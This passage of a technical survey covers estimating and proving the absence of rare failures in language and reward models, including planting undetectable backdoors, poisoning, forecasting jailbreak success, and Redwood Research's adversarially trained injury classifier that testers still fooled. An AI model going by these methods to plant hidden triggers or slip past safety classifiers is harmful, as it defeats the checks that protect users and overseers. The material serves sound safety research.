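The penalty is 0 for an exact estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often returned zero because it had found no failures. Wu and Hilton therefore fitted a curve that turned each method's raw outputs into positive estimates. With that adjustment, importance sampling did best and recombining internal states came second. A simpler method, which assumed a normal distribution and extrapolated from the tail of the token's scores, was barely better than giving the same answer for every token.

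Parulekar and Liu object that fitting the curve requires the true rates, which no developer would have. They keep the raw estimates and change the score to

$$\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu} (t-\mu)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much more the score penalizes underestimates than overestimates. The penalties are about equal at $\alpha = 1.5$, and at $\alpha = 2$ the formula matches Wu and Hilton's score except for $\varepsilon$. The score is "proper", meaning that an estimator does best by reporting its actual estimate. Parulekar and Liu weight the results so that equal proportional errors count about equally at every rarity. The table gives average losses on the four-layer model, where lower is better within each column.

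| Method | Balanced penalty ($\alpha = 1.5$) | Underestimates cost more ($\alpha = 2$) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Importance sampling, tokens changed independently | 707 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk through whole inputs | 380 | 279,000 |
| Recombined internal states | 47 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 28 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling now comes last, mainly because some of its estimates are zero, though Parulekar and Liu also improved the recombination results by fixing a bug in the code for recombining states. Splitting is more accurate overall, but recombination tends to overestimate, which helps its score when underestimates are penalized more heavily. Recombination is also 300 to 400 times faster. A developer who mainly fears understating a risk might reasonably choose it over splitting.

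In a check on 264 tokens, splitting's error had a standard deviation across tokens of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude (a factor of 5 to more than 1,000), depending on the setting. When Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimate for the same token, the runs typically agreed to within about 25%, so close agreement between runs is poor evidence that an estimate is right. The true rates are also uncertain, because an event with a rate of $10^{-9}$ would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, but that uncertainty is too small to explain errors this large.

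### Training a copy of the model to fail

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use importance sampling to estimate how often a model produces a rare output for one fixed prompt. Their proposal is a copy of the model that they fine-tune to produce the event more often. At each step they sample from the current copy $q$ and adjust it to increase

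$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[S(y) - \lambda R(y)\big]$$

The term $S$ is a smooth signal that guides the copy towards the event, even before the event has occurred. $R$ measures how far the copy has moved from the original model. Without it, the copy would learn one easy way to produce the event and neglect the others, as in the example with two bad answers. The method increases $\lambda$ when the importance weights become too uneven and reduces it when they are more even than necessary. But these weights come only from the copy's samples, so the method cannot rule out an important kind of failure that the copy never produces.

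In most of the test events, a particular token appeared somewhere in the output. For example, when GPT-2 Small continues "Once upon a time" for 50 tokens, about six in 100,000 continuations include "Sorceress". At every position the model assigns a probability to every possible token, including those it doesn't choose. The event's rate equals the sum of the target token's probabilities up to its first appearance, averaged over ordinary samples. Yang and colleagues used this to find the true rates accurately, down to $10^{-9}$, without waiting for the events to happen.

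They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion. For 60 GPT-2 events with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, they made each estimate from 128 samples after training. For a typical event, 95% of those estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the truth. For 50-token outputs and rates between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, while ordinary sampling needed 92 million. Including the compute for training the copy, the method used about 1/950 as much compute as ordinary sampling.

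The advantage shrank when the event needed several tokens. For outputs that contained "the", "was" and "connect" in any order, the saving was only about 11-fold, and for more common combinations it was too small to make up for the training. These tests also gave the method an informative signal $S$, and it is much less clear what that signal should be for a failure such as "the answer is subtly wrong".

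### From a small test to a large deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment will be. The first step is to measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives a number for every prompt, even if no sampled answer was bad.

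Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The theory of extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the following quantity grows in a straight line with $\ln n$ once $n$ is large:

$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big)$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it. In the invented example below, a developer has tested 1,000 prompts, so the first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts.

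| Prompts ($n$) | Elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

One set of experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test.

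### What a rate would mean for a reward model

Wu and Hilton, like Parulekar and Liu, estimate a rate over inputs for a model that always outputs its most likely token. Angell et al. and Yang et al. fix the prompt and estimate a rate over one model's randomly sampled outputs. Jones et al. combine the two by measuring each prompt's rate over outputs and then extrapolating over prompts.

A reward model always gives the same text the same score, so any failure rate must be over its inputs. When a policy generates the answers being scored, those inputs are the policy's outputs, so the failure rate over inputs can also be a rate over sampled outputs. A developer could therefore fine-tune a copy of the policy to produce high-scoring bad answers more often, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the original policy produces them.

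None of these experiments estimated the rate of boundary failures. The closest is a test by Yang and colleagues, which estimated how often a simple profanity classifier gave an output a probability above 0.999. For ten-token outputs from GPT-2, their method needed 64 samples after training to get within a factor of ten of the true rate, while ordinary sampling needed about 35,000. But a high score alone is not a boundary failure, which would be text that the classifier scores as profane and a reader would not consider profane.

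A judge's false alarms would also distort the estimate. Suppose the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly rejects one good answer in 1,000. The estimate will settle at about one in 1,000, and more samples will make it more precise but no closer to the true rate. The token events avoid this problem because a simple rule determines exactly whether each one occurred. To measure a boundary-failure rate of one in a billion, a developer would need a judge with a false-alarm rate well below that, or a way to recheck the cases with the largest weights.

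### When optimisation changes the distribution

Each of these rates holds for a particular distribution. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request, as happens in ordinary use, could shift the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. An optimiser changes the distribution much more systematically and can turn a one-in-a-million failure into the usual output, as the earlier best-of-$n$ calculation showed.

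A formula in the work of Yang and colleagues makes it possible to say how much protection a low starting rate gives. They break the distance between two models into several parts, none of which can be negative. If the starting policy fails at a rate $\mu$ and an optimised policy no more than $K$ nats away fails at a rate $r$, it follows that

$$r\ln\frac{r}{\mu} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-\mu} \le K$$

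Solving for $r$ gives the highest failure rate that the optimised policy could have:

| Starting failure rate | 0.1 nats away | 1 nat away | 10 nats away |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |
| One in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% |

If the failure starts out a million times rarer, the limit falls by only about half. These figures assume the worst case, in which the optimiser finds the failures and uses its whole distance budget to make them more common.

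Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-$n$ sampling can't raise the probability of any answer more than $n$-fold. A distance of 10 nats corresponds to about 60,000 samples. If the starting failure rate is one in a billion, at most 0.006% of the selected answers will be failures, compared with the general limit of 52%. An accurate estimate of the starting policy's failure rate would therefore be useful to a developer who only selects among its answers.

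A developer could re-estimate the rate at regular intervals during reinforcement learning. A test with 10,000 samples would miss an increase from one in a billion to one in a million, but a good estimator might detect it in time for the developer to stop training. This would take a lot of sampling, since Yang and colleagues used 38,400 samples to train the copy for a single event on a single prompt. The estimator would also have to detect new kinds of failure as training made them more common.

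Another option is to include the hostile inputs in the distribution from the start. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often a language model breaks a safety policy when a chosen fraction $\eta$ of users are trying to make it do so. If $a$ is the failure rate with ordinary users and $b$ the rate with hostile ones, the overall rate is

$$(1-\eta)\,a + \eta\, b$$

If $a$ is one in a billion, $b$ is 1% and $\eta$ is 0.1%, all invented values, the overall rate is one in 100,000, and hostile users account for almost all of it. Estimating the rate therefore requires knowing how those users behave, and a developer would likewise have to guess what an optimiser will try.

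Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure rate on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input that might occur in deployment. If it gave every input at least a millionth of its probability in deployment, the failure rate in deployment could be at most a million times the estimate. To keep that rate below one in 1,000, the estimate would have to be below one in a billion, which is about as rare as any event these methods have been tested on. Optimisation can reach much rarer inputs, such as the high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found, which has a probability of about $10^{-582}$ under an ordinary chat model. Even a very small estimate would not guarantee a low failure rate. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds, which need the methods of proof in the next section.

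## What can be proved about finding every failure

A proof could in principle establish whether a model has failures that sampling missed. People often confuse three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that a model has failures, that its failures are hard to find, and that their absence is hard to prove. One reward model fails on triple-spaced political answers, and a search found these failures with fairly little effort. A model with no failures could still be impossible to certify as free of them. A developer can also know that a model has a failure but have no practical way to find an input that triggers it.

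### Search by queries alone

Suppose a model accepts $N$ possible inputs and exactly one of them is a failure. A tester can submit any input and recognises the failure on sight, but the other outputs give no hint of where it is. Repeating an input is pointless, so a search is just an order in which to try all $N$. If the failure is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, the average number of queries is

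$$\frac{1+2+\dots+N}{N} = \frac{N+1}{2}$$

Inputs of 40 bits give $N = 2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, so the search takes about $5.5 \times 10^{11}$ queries on average. At 1,000 queries a second, that takes about 17 years. Forty bits is very short for text, since three tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000 carry 54 bits.

If $k$ failures are scattered at random among $N$ inputs, a tester finds the first after $(N+1)/(k+1)$ queries on average and the last after $k(N+1)/(k+1)$. With 1,000 failures among the 40-bit inputs, finding one takes about 1.1 billion queries on average, and finding them all requires trying about 99.9% of the inputs. A tester who doesn't know the number of failures has to try every input to show that none is left.

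The computer scientist Dana Angluin studied problems like this in the 1980s. In her framework, a learner identifies an unknown set by asking a teacher questions. A membership query asks whether a particular input is in the set. An equivalence query proposes a complete description of the set, and the teacher confirms it or gives a counterexample. If the set contains exactly one of $N$ possible inputs, a learner with only membership queries may need $N-1$ of them to identify it. A learner with equivalence queries needs only one, because it can propose the empty set and the teacher must give the set's only member as the counterexample. Angluin also showed that a learner with both kinds of query can efficiently identify any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it.

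A developer who tests one answer is making a membership query. Nobody can answer the equivalence queries, because that would require producing a counterexample whenever the learner's description is wrong, which is the same problem as finding failures. Random tests can replace equivalence queries, but they guarantee only a description that is probably right about most inputs from the test distribution, so it may miss rare failures.

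### When the outputs give hints

A real reward model's scores usually do give hints about where its failures are. TOMPA, for example, used the score to find high-scoring nonsense that a sample of 800 random strings had missed. Some kinds of function have enough structure that we can prove queries work. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) points out that a learner that chooses its own queries can efficiently learn a decision tree of moderate size, well enough to be right about nearly all random inputs.

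But even a tiny network can contain a failure that leaves no trail. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a secret 40-bit password, and let $m_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ of the input matches it and 0 if not. A single ReLU can compute

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{40} m_i - 39\Big)$$

The result is 1 for the password and 0 for every other input, including those with 39 bits right. The full bound therefore applies to a tester limited to queries. Anyone who can read the weights can find the password at once, because the weight on each bit is positive where the password has a 1 and negative where it has a 0. Developers have the weights of their own reward models, so the query bound does not determine what they can find.

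### Proofs that use the weights

Formal verification treats a network as a system of equations and tries to prove a statement about every input in some range. Suppose a small network gives an input $x$ between 0 and 3 the score

$$r(x) = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x-1)$$

and a developer wants to prove that the score never exceeds 1. When $x$ is at most 1, the second ReLU outputs zero and the score is $x$, which is at most 1. When $x$ is greater than 1, the score is $x - 2(x-1) = 2 - x$, which is less than 1. Two lines of algebra have covered infinitely many inputs.

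Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that searches for an input that breaks the desired property and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver rules out every case, the property holds.

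"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests its method on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It proves, for example, that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem, deciding whether any input breaks a property of this kind, is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, because anyone can run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as solving a large logic puzzle in which every clause requires at least one of three conditions to be true. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

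$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

This is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. A network that adds up these values for $n$ clauses outputs $n$ only when its input solves the whole puzzle. A fast method for deciding whether some input makes the network output $n$ would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

That result is about the hardest networks, and ordinary ones may be much easier. *Reluplex* itself handled networks with too many cases for any computer to list. A counterexample is short and quick to check, however long it took to find. But the result also implies that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some networks without failures have no comparably short proof that they have none.

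Verification tools have since handled some image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually to prove that small changes to one particular image don't change its label. Eight teams entered the field's annual competition in 2025, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 the organisers still set out to compare the tools' scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The reward models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked are much larger than those classifiers, with 27 to 340 billion parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) calls the opacity of language models a fundamental challenge for certification, and uses automata theory to seek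 simpler descriptions of what they compute.

### A certificate needs a written target

A solver can use "far enough away" because it can be written as an inequality about distance. Nobody knows how to write "helpful" or "diamond" that way, partly because the concepts themselves leave some cases open. So a much faster solver still would not certify that a reward model has no boundary failures, though it could certify narrower statements.

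Some of Katz and colleagues' proofs show only that small changes to certain inputs don't change the network's advice. Such a proof doesn't require a definition of the target concept, but it also doesn't show that the advice is right. If a reward model overrates an answer, the same kind of proof would guarantee that it overrates the neighbouring answers too.

A developer could also certify that a known pattern has little effect, for example that tripling any combination of the spaces in a given answer never raises its score by more than 0.1. An answer with 20 spaces has about a million versions, which a computer scoring 1,000 a second could check in about 17 minutes. An answer with 100 spaces has about $10^{30}$, too many to check one by one, so the developer would need a proof that covers many versions at once. Both methods only work for patterns that someone has already thought to check.

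A second reward model can stand in for the target, because "no answer scores above average on the first model and very low on the second" is a precise statement about two networks. Proving it for every answer up to some length would rule out the failures that Adv-RM looks for in those answers, but not errors that both models share.

### Planted flaws that no efficient test detects

Cryptography gives a different reason why it can be hard to prove that a model has no failures. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by altering a few of its details.

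The paper's most general result applies to any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most of modern cryptography also requires. Under that assumption, the company can change a classifier so that no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the changed version and the original differ. Reading the weights may reveal that the classifier contains a backdoor, but it doesn't help to find an input that triggers it.

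The other result shows how to hide the backdoor's existence too. It applies only to networks with one hidden layer, where training sets the hidden weights at random and fits only the output weights. Even with all the weights and the training data, no efficient test can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. For one version, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For the ReLU version, they assume that it is hard to detect a sparse pattern in noisy data.

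This limits what certificates can do. Suppose honest training produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. The backdoored classifiers would look the same, but close to every input there would be another that they misclassified. An efficient certifier that approved the honest classifiers and rejected the backdoored ones could tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. So an efficient certifier that avoided approving backdoored classifiers would have to reject nearly all the honest ones too.

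A bank can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging the classifier's output over many copies of an input, each with a little random noise added, cancels the effect of small changes. The bank has to know roughly how large the changes might be. A company that knows how much noise the bank adds can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

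### Detecting a flaw when its input arrives

Christiano and colleagues give the inspector the easier job of deciding whether a particular input triggers a flaw. For a reward model, this would mean checking each answer as the model scores it and ignoring suspicious scores.

The task can be defined as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses an ordinary function $f$ and a distribution of inputs, and a trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker next makes a flawed function $f^*$, which must differ from $f$ on the trigger but can differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it together with both functions could take two equally ordinary functions and call either one the original.

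With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible combination. The defender uses the suspect function to label a small random sample of inputs, then learns a new function from those labels. A small enough sample probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the new function tends to give the input in question the same label as the original function would. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most of the new labels for that input differ from the suspect function's label.

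In the proof, the defender's chance of losing is at most about $15d\varepsilon$. If $d$ is 1,000 and the flaw affects one input in a million, that is 1.5%. Unlike in random testing, rarer flaws are easier to catch here, because a function with a very rare exception stands out more from similar functions. For a network with billions of parameters, $d$ is probably in the billions too, so the guarantee would cover only flaws far rarer than one in a billion. The exact method would also take far too long to run.

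An efficient defender exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. No efficient defender exists for general circuits of manageable size, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from.

Decision trees can be defended without any learning. A tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. A random input has a $2^{-30}$ chance of reaching the end of any particular branch with 30 tests, so in a tree with 1,000 branches, fewer than one random input in a million needs 30 tests or more. An alteration that affects a small enough share of inputs will nearly always be at the end of a long branch. The defender counts the tests and raises an alarm if there are too many. Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic"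 when it uses the way a function reached its answer, and they say examples of such defences are scarce.

### Planted flaws and accidental ones

Boundary failures in reward models come from training, and nobody is trying to hide them. The impossibility theorems still rule out any efficient method guaranteed to work on every network, because such a method would have to work on the backdoored ones. But they don't show that ordinarily trained networks are hard to search. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone can exploit a natural adversarial example (an input that a model misclassifies after a small change), whereas their backdoors need a key. Their backdoors also work with much smaller changes to the input.

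*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a better reason to doubt that training hides errors as well as a cryptographer can. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the attacker's triggers, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples can learn the trigger rule by repeating the training. If no efficient method can learn the rule, training can't install it either, because training is itself an efficient learning method.

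Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

Raters' consistent mistakes also reach a reward model through labels. If a reward model has learned to favour confident wrong answers, that tendency must be learnable, and a developer with enough correctly labelled cases could work out where it applies. But those cases are hard to get. Kaneko's theorem covers reconstructing a rule from examples of it, but doesn't establish how hard the first example is to find. It also has little bearing on high scores for gibberish, which no label determined. Those scores depend on the network's design and its random starting weights,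 though ordinary random weights aren't chosen to hide anything.

The encouraging results apply less well to flaws that arise in training. In the game, learning a new function from samples works because the flaw was an arbitrary exception that the new function is unlikely to repeat. Christiano and colleagues accept that this defence is unsatisfying for flaws that arise in training, since a similar learning process produced them. For example, a vote among the five reward models that all marked down hedged answers would confirm the error. A mechanistic defence might do better. Developers can also examine the whole training process and all its data, which the defender in the game cannot do.

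### Errors close to most inputs

Geometry alone can put an error near almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A point's distance from the centre fully determines the right answer.

One network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points, but gradient ascent on its loss, restricted to the sphere, still found errors. On the inner sphere, a point was on average 0.18 from the nearest error, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

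Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness does not depend on the network. If any model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution.

| Share misclassified | Largest average distance, 500 dimensions | Largest average distance, 50,000 dimensions |
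|---|---:|---:|
| One in 100 | 0.104 | 0.010 |
| One in a million | 0.213 | 0.021 |
| One in a billion | 0.268 | 0.027 |

In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Packing the errors into a cap around one pole keeps them as far as possible from the rest of the surface, but a cap that covers 1% of the surface still reaches almost to the equator.

An error is easier to find when errors are nearby, since a local search can start almost anywhere. Moving the errors farther away is much harder. Cutting the error rate from one in 100 to one in a billion makes the nearest error only 2.6 times as distant.

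The same experiments include a simpler network for which the absence of errors is easy to prove. Its boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 numbers, and it is right about every point if and only if all 500 lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on an unlimited supply of points, all 500 were in this range, which proved that the network had no errors. After training on only a million points, 325 were out of range, even though the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. When Gilmer and colleagues started from a perfect network and kept training it, errors could be found again after 1,000 steps, because training can make the worst case worse while lowering the average loss.

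For images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of images, and the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, that distance was only 1.3, so something other than the geometry of the sphere must have brought the errors closer. *From Approximation to Emergence* also concludes that the sphere result alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice. The result would be even harder to apply to reward models, because text has no natural equivalent of distance on a sphere.

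### Whether the breaking point is knowable

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) claims that developers cannot locate in advance the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. The argument does not depend on finding any particular bad input.

Maier and colleagues write $M$ for the score that training maximises, $G$ for what the developers really want, and $\xi = M - G$ for the gap between them. Training never makes $M$ match $G$ exactly, because data and computing power are finite and nobody can state $G$ in full. Recent theorems suggest that the effect of optimising $M$ depends on how common extreme values of $G$ and $\xi$ are. If very high values of $G$ are more common than very large gaps, choosing higher scores keeps helping. As large gaps become relatively more common, optimisation stops helping and eventually makes things worse. Maier and colleagues argue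 that without a formula for $G$, nobody can know how common large gaps are, and so nobody can tell at what point this happens.

The theorems cover only certain families of distributions, and the last step of the argument is not proved. People can judge samples of a system's output without a formula for quality. Overoptimisation can also be fairly predictable, as Gao and colleagues showed with their best-of-$n$ curve, although they used a gold model in place of human judgement.

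The claim is more convincing if it means that no estimate of the breaking point is guaranteed to be right. Most judged samples are ordinary outputs, but the heavy-tail proof by Kwa and colleagues shows that scores too rare to sample can determine the result.

Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, which developers could impose by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting a model's capacity. This proposal works only if developers can estimate the breaking point at least roughly, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a margin was wide enough. On the strongest reading of the argument, they can't make even a rough estimate.

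## Retraining on failures and narrowing the concept

Even when developers cannot find every failure or prove that none is left, they can retrain the model on the failures they find. They can also change the concept, or use its score less aggressively, so that the failures they miss do less harm.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at retraining by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one, and a classifier is meant to block the new sentence if it describes someone being injured. A boundary failure is a sentence that describes an injury but that the classifier accepts.

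Labellers followed an exact definition. A sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, a living person or animal suffered a new injury or an earlier injury turned out to be worse than it had seemed. The injury had to begin by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted.

The team searched for failures in three ways and retrained the classifier after each. First, contractors wrote stories while watching the classifier's score. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased the stories that had fooled it. Finally, contractors rewrote injurious stories with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. About 19,000 examples from these searches replaced the same number of ordinary ones in the training data.

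| | Original classifier | After all retraining |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

After retraining, failures took about twice as long to find, and the classifier did no worse on ordinary text. Its error rate on ordinary text was low mostly because of a very strict cut-off, which blocked any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%. Readers still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. The test on ordinary text found only two misses before retraining and two after, too few to show whether retraining had made such misses rarer.

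Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, was much less positive in his retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted as dmz (2022). After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The retrained classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass. Ziegler concluded that retraining had neither lowered the failure rate on random stories nor removed the worst failures.

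### Why resistance to one search says little about another

The contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the story, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. In one, a character only hints that somebody's throat was cut the day before. The classifier therefore had little training on blatant injuries disguised by odd wording, and the team member who looked for such examples soon found one.

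The time needed to find a failure depends only on the failures within that search's reach. Suppose a classifier has 10,000 failures, of which the contractors' methods can reach 1,000, and retraining removes 500 of those. The contractors will need about twice as long to find the next one, but the total has fallen by only 5%. (These figures are invented.)

Retraining can also teach a model to recognise the attack instead of the error. dmz suspects that this explains much of Redwood's improvement, because rewritten stories have telltale signs that a classifier can learn to reject. Even so, the classifier had not learned the rewritten examples well. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it accepted more than 99% of the rewrites held back from training, although most of them described injuries.

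Some of the improvement carried over between searches, since contractors without the tool also needed twice as long. But this is a weak test, because they were the same kind of people writing the same kind of story.

A reader of the retrospective reported that GPT-3 classified the exploding-eyes sentence as injurious when asked to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the team had found the sentence by attacking a different model. Comparing the two models would require attacking GPT-3 with the same tools.

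Ziegler advised training on the worst failures and updating the model much more often, so that attackers have to keep changing tactics. Redwood had updated its classifier only once while collecting rewrites with the tool. Frequent updates are easier when a program does the attacking. Ziegler and colleagues had tried training a language model to write stories on which two classifiers disagreed, but the classifier that flagged a story was often wrong, and the stories lacked variety.

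Adv-RM later applied a similar idea successfully to reward models, but policies trained with the retrained reward models still became sycophantic. Automation has made patching faster, but what gets patched still depends on what the attacker tries.

### The burrito and the next poison

Patching also depends on how much a model learns from each example. Suppose the system in the earlier burrito example has seen five burritos and five other objects, and must now make a burrito that is safe to eat. Its developers could add a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin as a negative example. But as Arbital points out, the system might then avoid botulinum and still use ricin. If the developers add ricin too, the system might use radioactive iodine.

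New training examples can sometimes correct an agent's behavior well beyond the cases they cover. In the video game CoinRun, an agent crosses a level from left to right to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. In new levels, the agents ran to the end and missed coins that were elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with training coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and those agents learned to find coins anywhere.

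Position in a level is a single quantity, though, and coins all look alike, whereas poisons have little in common except their effect on people. A system that already had the concept "poisonous" might learn the general lesson from one poisoned burrito, but without that concept it would have to learn about each poison separately.

Arbital proposes using a conservative concept, a simple rule that covers the positive examples and as little else as possible. The rule would have to allow a sixth burrito that differs from the first five, but nothing very unlike them. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative in this sense than "all odd numbers". Developers then wouldn't have to think of every poison, as long as they had good examples that contained none.

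A simple way to formalise this is to consider every rule $C$ that fits the labels and choose the one that minimises

$$K(C) + \alpha\,\mu(C)$$

Here $K(C)$ is the length of the rule, $\mu(C)$ is the share of all possible objects that it accepts, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for breadth. The last three columns of this invented example give the total for different values of $\alpha$, and the rule with the lowest total is selected.

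| Rule | Length | Share accepted | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 20$ | $\alpha = 100{,}000$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Burrito-shaped and made of common elements | 5 | 40% | 5 | 13 | 40,005 |
| Tortilla around ingredients like those in the examples | 8 | 2% | 8 | 8.4 | 2,008 |
| Exact copy of one of the five burritos | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Without a penalty for breadth, the system picks the rule that allows poison, but a very high penalty limits it to exact copies. Taylor and colleagues (2016), in a research agenda for AI alignment, describe the same problem using screwdrivers as an example. The simplest concept might include extremely tiny screwdrivers, while the narrowest would include only the 10,000 that the system had seen, which it couldn't duplicate precisely. Taylor and colleagues doubt that "conservative" describes a single natural kind of concept. The formula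 somewhat supports that doubt because its answer depends on $\alpha$ and on how someone measures the share of possible objects.

A reader of the Arbital page asked whether an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives would achieve the same thing. It wouldn't if the penalty applied only to labelled examples. None of the five non-burritos contains ricin, so neither the broad rule nor the narrow one produces false positives on them, and the classifier would pick the broad rule because it is shorter.

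### Causes, new cases and strong optimisation

A poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one, so a concept of what burritos look like could be very narrow and still include burritos with any invisible poison. According to Arbital, the boundary must therefore go around the burritos that caused the training images, as the system models them, rather than around the images.

Taylor and colleagues sketch how a system might learn to look past appearances. Suppose a person puts a sandwich in a room, creating the goal state $G$. The system summarises each state $S$ by a short list of numbers $\varphi(S)$ and gives it the value

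$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert^2$$

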